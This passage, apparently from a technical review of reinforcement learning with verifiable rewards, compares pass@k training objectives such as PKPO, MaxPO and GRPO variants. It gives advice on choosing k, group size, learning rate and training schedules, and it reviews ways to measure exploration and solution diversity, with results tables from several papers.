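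Most of the other surrogates, including Skew-R's despite its regularizer, also have their maximum at p = 1. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe one exception, which adds λ times the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome to GRPO's surrogate. The best value of p is still 1 for λ up to about 1.5, but it falls to about 0.77 at λ = 2. Even this objective only rewards having a certain share of wrong answers, without rewarding answers for differing from one another.

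Training for pass@k can reward giving different answers when the model cannot tell two kinds of problem apart. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of such problems and answer B on the other 40%, and let q be the probability that the model answers A. Training for pass@1 pushes q to 1, which gives 60% with either one attempt or two. Pass@2 is 0.6(1 − (1 − q)²) + 0.4(1 − q²), which is highest at q = 0.6. The model then scores 52% with one attempt but 76% with two. Different answers help because each is right on some of the problems, but pass@k would still not reward two different derivations of answer A.

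A policy that coordinated its attempts could do even better, solving every problem in two attempts by answering A first and B second. These formulas do not train that behaviour because they assume the model draws each answer independently.

### The case against pass@k as an objective

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues from the same gradient formula that pass@k is useful for diagnosis but unsuitable as a training target. On any one problem, the factor k(1 − p)^(k−1) only rescales the pass@1 gradient, so training for pass@k adds no new search direction. When p is close to 0, the factor is large, but the model samples no correct answers, so there is no gradient to rescale. As p approaches 1, the factor vanishes and pass@k and pass@1 become equal, so Yu concludes that drawing k samples in training is then wasteful. Yu recommends using pass@k to measure how much a model could gain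 from repeated sampling, and training with methods that directly encourage exploration.

The statement about a single problem is correct, so a pass@k reward does not make a model search in places it would otherwise ignore. Pass@k training does lack signal near p = 0, but ordinary pass@1 training has the same weakness, which is therefore not a reason to prefer it. GRPO and RLOO already sample a group of answers, so a pass@k reward adds little computation if the code uses a closed-form formula.

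The vanishing factor near p = 1 is a disadvantage for anyone who needs a single good answer. At p = 0.5, pass@8 is already 99.6%, so training barely pushes the model towards p = 0.9. For someone who can use eight attempts, the vanishing factor is useful because it leaves more of each update for harder problems.

Yu's theorem about collapsing exploration is a less convincing objection to pass@k training. It considers a model that has found one type of correct solution and almost never samples another, and it shows that further updates concentrate probability on the first type. The proof assumes that updates make every sampled correct answer more likely, which is not true of pass@k rules with a suitable baseline. In a group of eight correct answers, leave-one-out minus one, MaxPO and the formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues all give each answer an advantage of 0.

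Davis and Recht reach a more cautious version of the same conclusion. If a model is flexible enough and training finds the true maximum, every increasing function of p leads to the same solution, which puts all probability on correct answers to every question. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions in classification, where the best one varies by task. They see no reason to prefer any other function to p itself, but they say that the choice may change the course of training and that its effects are hard to predict when there is more than one question.

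### Why the path matters

Training covers many problems and stops long before the success probability p reaches 1 on all of them. The gradient of average pass@k is an average of per-problem gradients, and multiplying those gradients by different positive numbers generally changes the direction of the average. A small step along the average pass@k gradient raises average pass@k more than any other step of the same length, just as a step along the ordinary gradient does for pass@1.

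Two problems with no shared weights already show the effect. Let one start at p = 0.5 and the other at p = 0.01, and give each its own adjustable log-odds. Follow the exact gradient of either average pass@1 or average pass@8, and stop both runs once they have moved the same total distance:

| Training target | p, easier problem | p, harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
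| Start | 0.50 | 0.010 | 25.5% | 53.7% |
| Pass@1 | 0.92 | 0.012 | 46% | 55% |
| Pass@8 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 32% | 78% |

With unlimited training, both runs would approach p = 1 on both problems. At this stopping point, however, each is clearly better on its own target. (The example leaves out sampling noise, which is considerable for the harder problem because so few of its groups contain a correct answer at the start.)

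Zheng analyzes finite training to explain why more weight on hard problems is not always better. At equal step length, the gain from a weighting depends on how much weight each problem gets, how much progress on it improves the metric, and how easily its p changes. Noise also matters, because a rule that amplifies groups with few successes also amplifies the randomness in those few answers. He therefore treats the strength of the weighting as a choice that depends on the metric and the training budget. His argument is theoretical, and he assumes that the problems' gradients are independent.

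Real models share weights across problems, so a training step that helps one problem can hurt another, as in sharpening. This strengthens the reply to Yu. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that pass@1 and pass@k training can conflict only through this kind of interference. If no problem's gradient works against another's, the gradients for all values of k agree at least in general direction, though they can still improve different problems first.

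Any weighting based on c is also limited because all problems share the same model parameters. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) discusses Liu's model of RLVR, in which problems share a set of solution strategies. Training that makes one strategy more common helps the problems it solves and can hurt those that need another. If two problems start with the same p, the formulas would give them the same initial weight, but p can then rise for one and fall for the other during training.

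## Choosing k, the number of samples and the schedule

Pass@k training adds one setting to an ordinary RLVR run, the target k, and changes which values work for two others, the group size n and the learning rate. Another choice is whether to keep one target throughout or finish with pass@1. Most of the evidence comes from 2025 experiments on open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

### Choosing k

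The natural choice for k is the number of attempts that people will make with the finished model. Walder and Karkhanis tested this by training models from two open-weight families, Google's Gemma2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, separately for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. They used 16 samples per problem and three random seeds. Gemma2-9B's scores on the MATH test problems, in percent:

| Target k | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@8 | pass@16 |
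|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 28.6 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 26.8 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| 16 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 44.8 |

(The last row uses Tang and colleagues' rule, which requires k to equal the group size.)

In each column up to pass@8, the model trained for that number of attempts scored best. Raising the target from 1 to 8 lowered pass@1 by about 1.5 points and raised pass@16 by 5.8 points. The evidence for the gain is stronger, because the gain is more than five times its standard error, while the loss is roughly twice its standard error.

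The other models and tasks show the same trade:

| Model and task | pass@1, k = 1 | pass@1, k = 8 | pass@16, k = 1 | pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma2-2B, MATH | 15.9 | 14.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemma2-2B, coding | 19.8 | 17.9 | 42.0 | 52.8 |

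For coding, Walder and Karkhanis trained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and tested on HumanEval. They used the share of unit tests passed as the training reward, so these runs optimized max@k. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, a higher k raised both pass@k and pass@1, so the trade-off between them is not universal.

The matching target won all 24 comparisons across three models, two tasks and four values of k. This is more consistent than one would expect with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.9 points, because many of the winning margins are only about a point.

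Some of the figures are also inconsistent with each other. An extra attempt helps only when all the earlier ones failed, so it can't add more to pass@k than the attempt before it. But for Llama trained with k = 1 on coding, the second attempt adds 0.07 points, while the third and fourth together add 1.8. These numbers can't come from a single set of samples, though they could arise if each column used new samples or a different checkpoint. Either way, a gap of a point or two between neighbouring cells is weak evidence for one k over another.

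A 2026 comparison by a separate group is less favourable to PKPO. Takashiro and colleagues trained with k = 2 and eight samples, so pass@2 should have improved most. But PKPO's pass@2 was lower than GRPO's on both Qwen2.5-Math-7B (42.6% against 45.5%) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (25.5% against 28.0%). PKPO overtook GRPO only at 32 attempts on the Qwen model and 128 on the Llama model. In Walder and Karkhanis's tables, by contrast, the k = 8 models lead the k = 1 models from the second attempt onwards.

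The baseline may explain part of this difference. MaxPO, which has the same target but advantages that sum to zero, reached 46.5% and 27.6% at two attempts, and it beat GRPO from two attempts upward with Qwen and from four upward with Llama. Walder and Karkhanis's sweep does not separate the effects of the baseline and the target, because its k = 1 runs subtract the mean reward of the other answers, while its runs with higher k use leave-one-out minus one, which never gives a negative advantage. About half of the pass@1 loss between k = 1 and k = 8 appears at k = 2, where the baseline also changes, so some of that loss may come from the baseline rather than the target.

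Takashiro and colleagues also compared k = 2 with k = 4 for MaxPO. Using k = 4 lowered pass@1 and raised pass@256 on both models, the same direction as in the PKPO sweep. They kept k = 2 as their default.

Matching k to the expected number of attempts is a sensible first guess, but not a precise rule. A GRPO run is a useful comparison, because if a pass@k method scores below GRPO at the k it was trained for, changing k may not fix the problem. People who will make hundreds of attempts don't need k in the hundreds, since Tang and colleagues raised pass@100 by training with k = 8.

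### Choosing n

An unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient requires at least k samples, and MaxPO requires at least k + 1. For the formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues, k = n is useless because the only subset of size k is the whole group. Its reward always equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

Methods that do work at k = n are noisier there. In Walder and Karkhanis's runs with 16 samples, training for k = 16 and training for k = 2 gave pass@16 scores within about half a point of each other on MATH and coding, for both Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Matching the training k to the number of attempts evaluated therefore had no apparent benefit.

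As k approaches n, the noise comes more from the overlap between subsets than from their shrinking number, the cause Walder and Karkhanis give. The number of subsets can't be the whole explanation, because 16 samples have 16 subsets of size 15 and also 16 of size 1. Any two subsets of size 15 share 14 answers, so averaging over them removes little noise, while subsets of size 1 share none.

The effect shows up when leave-one-out minus one estimates (1 − p)^(k−1), the factor in a correct answer's weight. For a problem with p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate, as a percentage of its average, is:

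| Group size n | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13% | 38% | 104% | – |
| 16 | 9% | 26% | 65% | 196% |

At k = n the estimate can only be 1, when all the other answers are wrong, or 0. With k = 8, doubling the group from 8 to 16 cuts the relative error from 104% to 65%, and 32 samples would bring it down to 43%. Keeping k at or below half of n avoids the worst of the noise. (This is only one source of noise. Which answers the model happens to sample is another, and it is present at every k.)

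Walder and Karkhanis also derive a formula for the variance of the pass@k estimate itself when n is large:

k² p (1 − p)^(2k−1) / n.

Doubling n halves the variance. As k rises with n fixed, the variance grows until k is about 1/p and then falls, so a large k adds the most noise on hard problems, which are the ones pass@k training is meant to help. The formula gives the variance of the score rather than the gradient, and is inaccurate when k is close to n.

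In their training curves, the lead of k = 8 over k = 4 was larger at 12 and 16 attempts than at 8. They see this as another sign of noise, but a simpler explanation is that a model trained for eight attempts should have its largest lead over one trained for four when both get many attempts.

Larger groups are also more likely to include a rare correct answer, whatever the value of k. If p = 0.01, the share of groups with at least one correct answer rises from 8% with 8 samples to 28% with 32. However, larger groups take more sampling time, or reduce the number of different problems per update if the total number of samples stays fixed. Because group size changes coverage even under ordinary GRPO, a comparison between two values of k should use the same n for both.

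### Choosing the learning rate

In the formula of Chen, Qin and colleagues, a larger k makes every advantage smaller. A lone success gets √((n − k)/k), which for n = 32 falls from 5.57 at k = 1 to 1.00 at k = 16. Successes in groups with more correct answers shrink faster:

| Target k (n = 32) | One correct answer | Four correct | Eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GRPO) | 5.57 | 2.65 | 1.73 |
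| 4 | 2.65 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1.73 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Chen, Qin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mazes with k = 4, 8 and 16. In all three runs, the training reward got past the plateau where pass@1 training stalls and eventually reached a fairly high level, but it rose more slowly when k was larger.

They then kept k = 8 and tried learning rates of 1e-6 (their standard setting), 2e-6 and 4e-6. With each increase, the turning point in the reward came earlier, and at the highest rate, pass@8 training was faster than pass@4 training. This fits the table, where moving from k = 4 to k = 8 divides the advantages by 1.5 to 2.4. Doubling the learning rate would roughly make up for that, and quadrupling it would more than make up for it.

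The smaller advantages may not fully explain the slowdown. Takashiro and colleagues used Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If every advantage shrank by the same factor, Adam would largely cancel the change, but it can't cancel the shift in weight between problems or the extra noise when fewer groups produce an update. Whatever the explanation, a higher learning rate sped up training in this test.

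A higher learning rate may also undo some of the coverage that pass@k training is supposed to protect. In Plyusov and colleagues' GRPO runs, lowering the rate raised pass@256 by 5.1 points. The maze test covered one task and one model, and only the pass@8 runs used the higher rates. Doubling the rate when the reward barely moves is a reasonable first step, as long as pass@k on held-out problems keeps rising.

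### When to return to pass@1

k can change during a run. Training for pass@k first can make rare correct answers common enough for pass@1 training to reinforce. If pass@8 training raises p on a hard problem from 0.01 to 0.10, the share of eight-sample groups with at least one success rises from 8% to 57%. Switching to pass@1 training can then raise p further, whereas pass@8 training does little to raise it once eight attempts are usually enough.

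Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then with k = 1. Pass@1 began to climb faster at the switch. They report that, compared with a model trained with k = 1 throughout, the final model had a higher pass@k for every k above 1 and no loss of pass@1. The switch took place within a single run, so the models can be compared after the same number of steps. However, they tried only one switching point and present the result as curves without repeated runs.

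Chen, Qin and colleagues did the same in two separate stages, using Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of computer-generated puzzles with checkable answers. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct and drew eight answers per puzzle for the evaluation. The scores are pass@1/pass@k, in percent:

| Training | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7/10.1 | 10.9/21.6 |
| Pass@1 | 12.9/21.3 | 45.2/56.0 |
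| Pass@k | 17.9/29.8 | 44.5/57.4 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8/40.6 | 46.8/57.9 |

For the 7B model, the two stages together more than doubled the pass@1 of ordinary training. For the 32B model they added 1.6 points.

Most of the gap between the two sizes comes from puzzles that the larger model learned under any rule. On the "crypto" puzzles, the 7B model scored 1.2% after pass@1 training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both. The 32B model reached 95.8% with pass@1 training alone, which left little room for a pass@k stage to improve it. On search puzzles, the 7B model similarly rose from 3.3% to 25.8%, while the 32B model stayed between 46% and 49% under all three schedules. If all seven puzzle categories counted equally, crypto would account for about two thirds of the 7B model's gain in the second stage. On sequential puzzles, the 7B model's score fell from 14.1% to 10.6%.

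At the opposite extreme, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.0% on crypto puzzles under every schedule, and the two stages raised their overall pass@1 by only 1.2 and 2.1 points over ordinary training. The large gain therefore seems to occur only when a model is close to learning a kind of puzzle but doesn't learn it under ordinary training. If so, the small gain at 32B may not mean that pass@k training stops working as models grow. Larger models might benefit again on harder problems, but these runs don't test that.

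Chen, Qin and colleagues give no step counts for the two stages, so the two-stage model may have trained for longer than the pass@1 model. On the crypto puzzles, where the score can jump from near zero to near 100% once the model finds the method, a longer pass@1 run might have made the same jump later. The missing control is a pass@1 run as long as both stages together. Pass@1 training plateaued early in their maze experiments, which makes it less likely that extra steps explain the whole improvement, but the mazes are a different task.

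Their mathematics runs give a more typical picture. They averaged two AIME exams and two sets of olympiad problems (pass@1/pass@k, in percent). The R1-Distill models are Qwen models that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek's R1:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@k | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.1/10.9 | 5.0/15.4 | 5.5/14.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.0/12.5 | 3.0/17.0 | 3.3/13.3 |
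| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 21.2/48.7 | 20.9/52.9 | 24.2/52.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28.8/57.6 | 29.0/60.9 | 31.4/58.6 |

In all four models, the second stage raised pass@1 but reduced the first stage's gain in pass@k. The final model still beat ordinary training on both measures. Repeating the cycle with the 1.5B model raised its pass@1 to 25.7 and its pass@k to 54.7, again with more training.

Chen, Qin and colleagues also tried the schedule on a small internal version of ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, which answers questions about images. Its average scores on MathVision (competition problems with diagrams) and MMMU (college-level questions) were 63.7/78.9 after pass@1 training, 63.0/80.0 after pass@k training and 64.4/80.7 after both. The methods rank the same way as in most of the text experiments, but the differences in pass@1 are under 1.5 points.

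Someone who can run only one training stage may also care about performance on unfamiliar tasks. The 7B model trained for pass@k on puzzles scored 47.7/63.5 on KORBench, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules that was not part of its training. The pass@1 model scored 37.7/45.6, almost the same as the untrained model's 36.5/45.9. The pass@k model also scored higher on AIME 2025, with 7.1/22.4 against 5.4/19.1, but the 1.7-point difference in pass@1 is only about half a problem on a 30-problem exam. Only the KORBench gap is large enough to be persuasive, and it comes from one training run of each kind.

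None of these experiments compares different switching points. A reasonable rule is to switch when pass@k on held-out problems stops rising, and to stop the second stage if the drop in pass@k outweighs the gain in pass@1.

The switch also makes the updates larger. With n = 32, going from k = 8 to k = 1 in Chen, Qin and colleagues' formula triples the advantage of a lone success. When eight of the 32 samples succeed, it multiplies the advantage of each success by six. If the learning rate was raised for the first stage, it should therefore be lowered again for the second. PKPO users also need to change the baseline, because the leave-one-out-minus-one baseline subtracts nothing when k = 1.

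### Using both targets in the same run

Instead of switching at a fixed step, training can choose between the two targets problem by problem. Chen, Qin and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The first mixes the two advantages according to the group's success rate:

A = (c/n) · A_pass@k + (1 − c/n) · A_pass@1.

The weights may look backwards, because hard problems get mostly the pass@1 advantage and easy ones mostly the pass@k advantage. But the pass@k advantage is close to zero on easy problems, so giving it most of the weight there makes the update small. On hard problems, GRPO's larger advantages keep training fast. For correct answers with n = 8 and k = 4:

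| Correct answers c | GRPO | Pass@k formula | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +1.00 | +2.44 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +0.52 | +1.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.12 | +0.56 |
| 7 | +0.38 | 0 | +0.05 |

The second term of the formula is the Skew-R rule, which multiplies GRPO's advantages by 1 − c/n. The pass@k term adds very little, contributing 0.06 of the 0.56 when c = 4. The mixture is therefore closer to GRPO with less weight on easy problems than to an even blend of two targets.

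On Enigmata, the mixed rule improved both pass@1 and pass@8 of Qwen models faster than pure pass@k training. The mixed rule's advantages on hard problems are more than twice as large, so some of that speed may come from larger updates. A fair comparison would use a higher learning rate for the pass@k run.

The second method uses policy entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It averages the entropy of the sampled answers to each problem and ranks the problems by that average. The half with the highest entropy gets the pass@1 advantage, because the model is already trying varied answers there and can learn from the good ones. The other half gets the pass@k advantage. Chen, Qin and colleagues report that this beat training with either advantage alone, on both pass@1 and pass@k.

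However, entropy can be low because the model repeats a correct answer or because it repeats a wrong one. The pass@k advantage is zero if nearly all the answers are correct or if all of them are wrong. In the first case, the problem is left alone, as desired. In the second, the switch does nothing to make the model try something else. The rule therefore changes training only on low-entropy problems with some successes and some failures. It also always assigns half the problems to each target, even when the model's entropy has fallen on all of them.

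Both methods add choices that are hard to tune without a baseline, so it makes sense to try them only after a plain pass@k run and a run that switches once.

### Settings to start from

| Setting | Starting value | Reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target k | Expected number of attempts, but at most n/2 | The matching k did best in Walder and Karkhanis's sweep | Pass@k at the target is below that of a GRPO run |
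| Group size n | At least 2k; 16 or 32 if affordable | Noise rises quickly as k approaches n | Results vary widely between seeds, or few groups produce an update |
| Learning rate | The GRPO rate, doubled if progress is slow | Larger k shrinks the advantages | Held-out pass@k falls after the increase |
| Return to pass@1 | When held-out pass@k stops rising | The second stage usually raises pass@1 | Pass@k drops back to the level of ordinary training |
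| Learning rate after the switch | Back to the GRPO rate | The advantages grow several-fold at k = 1 | Sudden jump in update size at the switch |
| Mixed or entropy-guided targets | Off at first | Few tests, with no control for update size | No gain over pass@k training at a higher learning rate |

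## Checking whether the model explores more and gives more varied answers

Papers on pass@k training often claim that it makes a model explore more. "Exploration" can refer to at least four different measurements, and a model can improve on one while the others stay the same:

| What might change | How to measure it | Evidence for pass@k training |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved during training | Share of training problems with at least one correct sample so far | Higher on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and on MATH |
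| Policy entropy | Average uncertainty about the next token | Higher on MATH and on logic puzzles |
| Variety of wrong answers | Number of different final answers among failed attempts | Higher on mazes, in one experiment |
| Variety of correct methods | Number of different solution methods among correct attempts | None |

Pass@k rewards depend only on how many answers are correct, so any gain in variety is a side effect and needs its own measurement.

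Entropy takes the least extra computation to track, because training code already computes the next-token probabilities. At one position it equals −Σ q log q, where q is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. The policy entropy is the average over all positions.

Average token entropy measures variety in wording as much as variety in ideas. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two answers that use the quadratic formula look different token by token if only one includes every step, but they use the same method, while factoring would be a different one. Average entropy can also be low when a model's methods vary. Suppose a model chooses between two methods with equal probability at its first token, then writes 500 fully predictable tokens. Its average entropy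 is about 0.001, even though half of its answers use one method and half use the other.

### Problems solved at least once

Walder and Karkhanis track what they call the cumulative solve rate, the share of training problems for which the model has sampled a correct answer at least once. This measure matters most on hard tasks, because RLVR cannot reinforce a solution that the model has never sampled.

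Their clearest result comes from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. They took the easy public puzzles, trained on 80% of them with 16 samples per puzzle and tested on the rest. Each run continued until the cumulative solve rate had stayed the same for 1,000 steps. Averages over three seeds, in percent:

| Training | Gemma2-9B, solved in training | Gemma2-9B, test pass@1 | Gemma2-9B, test pass@16 | Llama-3.1-8B, solved in training | Llama-3.1-8B, test pass@1 | Llama-3.1-8B, test pass@16 |
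|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| k = 4 | 82.3 | 22.0 | 38.2 | 87.2 | 24.3 | 42.0 |
| k = 8 | 84.1 | 26.7 | 44.5 | 88.9 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| k = 16 (Tang and colleagues' rule) | 22.0 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 36.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| k = 1 with entropy bonus | 24.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 8.0 | 14.7 |

With k = 8, Gemma solved 84% of its training puzzles at least once, against 12% with ordinary training (k = 1), and its test pass@1 rose from 2.0% to 26.7%. The standard errors are between about 2 and 5 points, so the gap between k = 1 and k = 8 is far too large to be noise, but the gap between k = 4 and k = 8 on the training puzzles could be noise.

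It is less clear why ordinary training stalled. A pass@k reward can only affect training on a puzzle once the model has solved it at least once. The PKPO runs with higher k may have done better because they give extra weight to rarely solved puzzles, or because their baseline doesn't penalize wrong answers, as the baseline in the k = 1 runs does. The missing penalty can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues' rule doesn't penalize wrong answers either and did much worse. However, that rule also learns only from groups with exactly one success. A MaxPO run with k = 8 would help separate the two possible causes, since it has the same target but penalizes wrong answers.

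The cumulative solve rate also can only go up, and it rises with the number of samples even if the model learns nothing. If the chance p of solving a puzzle stays at 0.001 per attempt, a model that makes 16 attempts on each of 100 visits has an 80% chance of solving it at least once. Runs that stalled early also stopped early, so they had fewer attempts. After a thousand steps without a new success, though, a slightly longer run is unlikely to have closed the gap, and the test scores, which don't have this problem, show nearly the same ranking.

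The natural control is to sample the untrained model as often as the model being trained. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports this comparison for a model that writes formal proofs in Lean. With 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707 of them. During GRPO training, the model proved 7,860, only 153 more. A model can therefore solve many problems during training even if the training contributes little.

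The ARC result has two other limitations. Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B were small models in 2025, and the strongest systems have since nearly solved the benchmark (ARC Prize, which runs it, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026). Chen, Qin and colleagues also saw almost no effect on ARC-AGI-1 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its pass@1 rose from 2.4% to 3.3% after pass@1 training and to 4.0% after pass@k training. Its pass@k fell from 4.8% to 3.8% after pass@1 training and rose to 5.3% after pass@k training. Walder and Karkhanis trained only on easy ARC puzzles until progress stopped, which may explain much of the difference.

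On the 12,000 MATH training problems, where ordinary training does work, a higher k also raised entropy and gave a higher cumulative solve rate throughout the run.

### Entropy and two controls

Chen, Qin and colleagues found the same pattern in entropy on logic puzzles. Entropy fell to a low level and stayed there under pass@1 training, but with pass@k training it stayed fairly high and began to rise from about step 200.

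If high entropy itself caused better pass@k, rewarding entropy directly should work about as well as pass@k training. Both groups of researchers tried this by adding an entropy bonus to the training objective. In Chen, Qin and colleagues' maze runs, training collapsed with a bonus coefficient of 0.005. With coefficients of 0.001 and 0.003, training didn't collapse, but the model did worse than with pass@k training, and its performance could decline as training continued.

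Walder and Karkhanis gave the bonus a better chance, since they tried several coefficients for each model and task and kept the best result. Changes from ordinary training with k = 1, in points:

| Model and task | pass@1, entropy bonus | pass@1, k = 8 | pass@16, entropy bonus | pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | −1.4 | −1.6 | +1.4 | +5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | −2.6 | −2.5 | +1.4 | +5.1 |
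| Gemma2-9B, coding | −1.8 | −2.0 | +4.3 | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | −3.5 | −3.8 | +1.5 | +6.5 |

The entropy bonus reduced single-attempt accuracy about as much as pass@8 training did, but produced only a quarter to two fifths of the gain at 16 attempts. That makes sense, because the bonus encourages randomness at every step, including those where only one continuation is right. A rise in entropy during pass@k training is therefore a useful sign that the model has not collapsed onto one answer, but poor evidence that it has found anything new.

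As the other control, Chen, Qin and colleagues flipped the rewards of some wrong answers. Those runs also kept getting worse as training continued. The test is severe on hard problems because false successes can outnumber real ones. In a group of 32 answers with one success, flipping 10% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate they tried, creates about three false successes.

### Counting different wrong answers

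A model that fails in the same way every time has little chance of succeeding on the next attempt, so it is useful to measure how varied its wrong answers are. Chen, Qin and colleagues measured what share of the wrong answers on mazes were different from one another. This share stayed flat during pass@1 training, while pass@k training led to more varied wrong answers. They conclude that the model learns to try different answers when it is unsure.

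This is plausible, since pass@k favours spreading attempts when the model is uncertain which answer a problem needs. But the share of distinct answers among the wrong ones also rises when there are fewer wrong answers. If a model's wrong answers are always spread evenly over the same ten possibilities, 30 wrong answers will include about 9.6 distinct ones, or 32%, while five will include about 4.1, or 82%. Since the pass@k model solved many more mazes, some of the reported increase could come from this effect.

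The remedy is to compare equal numbers of wrong answers, and the formula is already familiar. Suppose a model gives M wrong answers to a problem, and Mᵢ of them are answer i. The expected number of different answers in a random selection of m is

Σ [1 − C(M − Mᵢ, m) / C(M, m)],

where the sum runs over the different answers. Each term is the pass@k estimator with Mᵢ in place of c, because it gives the chance that answer i appears at least once among m draws. (Ecologists use the same formula, under the name rarefaction, to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.)

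For example, take 12 wrong answers in which four different values appear six, four, one and one times. The raw share of different values is 4/12, or 33%. For m = 4, the terms are 0.97, 0.86, 0.33 and 0.33, so four of these wrong answers contain about 2.5 different values on average. A more accurate model might give only four wrong answers, with three different values. Its raw share is 75%, but comparing both models on four wrong answers gives a much smaller difference, 3.0 against 2.5.

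### Counting different methods

Variety among correct answers is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide when two solutions use the same method. Hu and colleagues define cover@n as the share of a problem's known human methods that appear among the model's correct answers in n attempts. They chose 20 hard problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and collected human solutions, typically three to five per problem. They merged solutions that shared a core idea, then matched the model's correct answers to the resulting list by hand.

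Their training method, which rewards rare approaches, improved cover@32 on four of the 20 problems and tied with the untrained Qwen2.5 model on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the untrained model found two of the five known methods and the trained model found all five. These examples are encouraging, but the comparison doesn't include a GRPO-trained model. A model that gives more correct answers also has more chances to show a second method, so comparing methods requires the same correction for sample size as comparing wrong answers.

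Neither Walder and Karkhanis nor Chen, Qin and colleagues report how many different methods their models use to solve problems. The pass@k formulas don't reward using different methods, but they could still help preserve them. They stop updating the model on a problem earlier than GRPO does, so training on that problem doesn't keep pushing the model towards the solution it already produces most often. Comparing a few hundred solutions from two models, one trained with a pass@k formula and one with GRPO, could test whether this makes a difference.

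### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

Several other methods reward variety directly. The papers on the four methods described in most detail below compare them with GRPO and similar baselines but not with pass@k training, so their gains cannot be ranked against those of PKPO or MaxPO.

He et al. start from a problem that pass@k formulas do not address. Every correct answer in a group gets the same advantage, yet training does not make every correct answer more likely. They took the proofs sampled for the first 800 training theorems, ranked each group's proofs by their probability under the original model, and checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of GRPO training. The proofs that were already more likely had often become more probable, but the least likely ones almost never had. They call this rank bias and suspect that the optimizer causes it, since nothing in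 GRPO's objective favours likely answers.

Their remedy lowers the reward for correct answers that the model already finds likely. If the answers in a group of n are ranked from 0 for the likeliest to n − 1 for the least likely, a correct answer gets

1 − 0.25 × (n − rank)/n,

and a wrong one still gets 0. In a group of eight, the reward runs from 0.75 to 0.97. If the likeliest and the least likely answers are the only correct ones, their GRPO advantages become +1.42 and +2.00 instead of +1.73 each. He and colleagues skip groups in which every answer is correct, because there the ranking alone would decide which answers training pushes down.

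They also found that taking two or three gradient steps on each batch helps. The first step moves the likely answers up to the limit set by GRPO's clip, so the later steps act mostly on the unlikely ones. Each extra gradient step takes about 70 seconds, compared with 190 seconds for a normal training step. Taking four gradient steps per batch made training unstable.

The number of theorems proved during one pass through the training set gives a way to separate the changes:

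| Training | Proved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| Stronger penalty for drifting, two gradient steps | 8,008 |
| Stronger penalty for drifting, unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| All three changes | 8,065 |

The full recipe proves 205 more theorems than GRPO, but only 57 of them, or 0.6 percentage points, come from adding the unlikeliness reward to the other two changes. He et al. report that the stronger penalty alone did little to improve pass@k at large k. In a larger run, the full recipe raised pass@128 on held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard theorem-proving benchmark, the rise was only from 49.2% to 50.6%.

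The number of unique proofs generated at each step fell throughout training under the other settings, but with the full recipe it fell and then recovered. This count can include proofs that differ only in wording, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that the model kept more methods.

### Rewarding rare methods

*Rewarding the Rare* uses a larger language model as a judge to sort all the answers to a problem by method. It then divides each answer's GRPO advantage by f^α, where f is the number of answers in the group that use the same method and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, three of them use one method, the fourth uses another, and no incorrect answer uses either. With α = 0.5, the three common solutions get an advantage of +0.58 each instead of +1.00, and the rare one keeps its +1.00.

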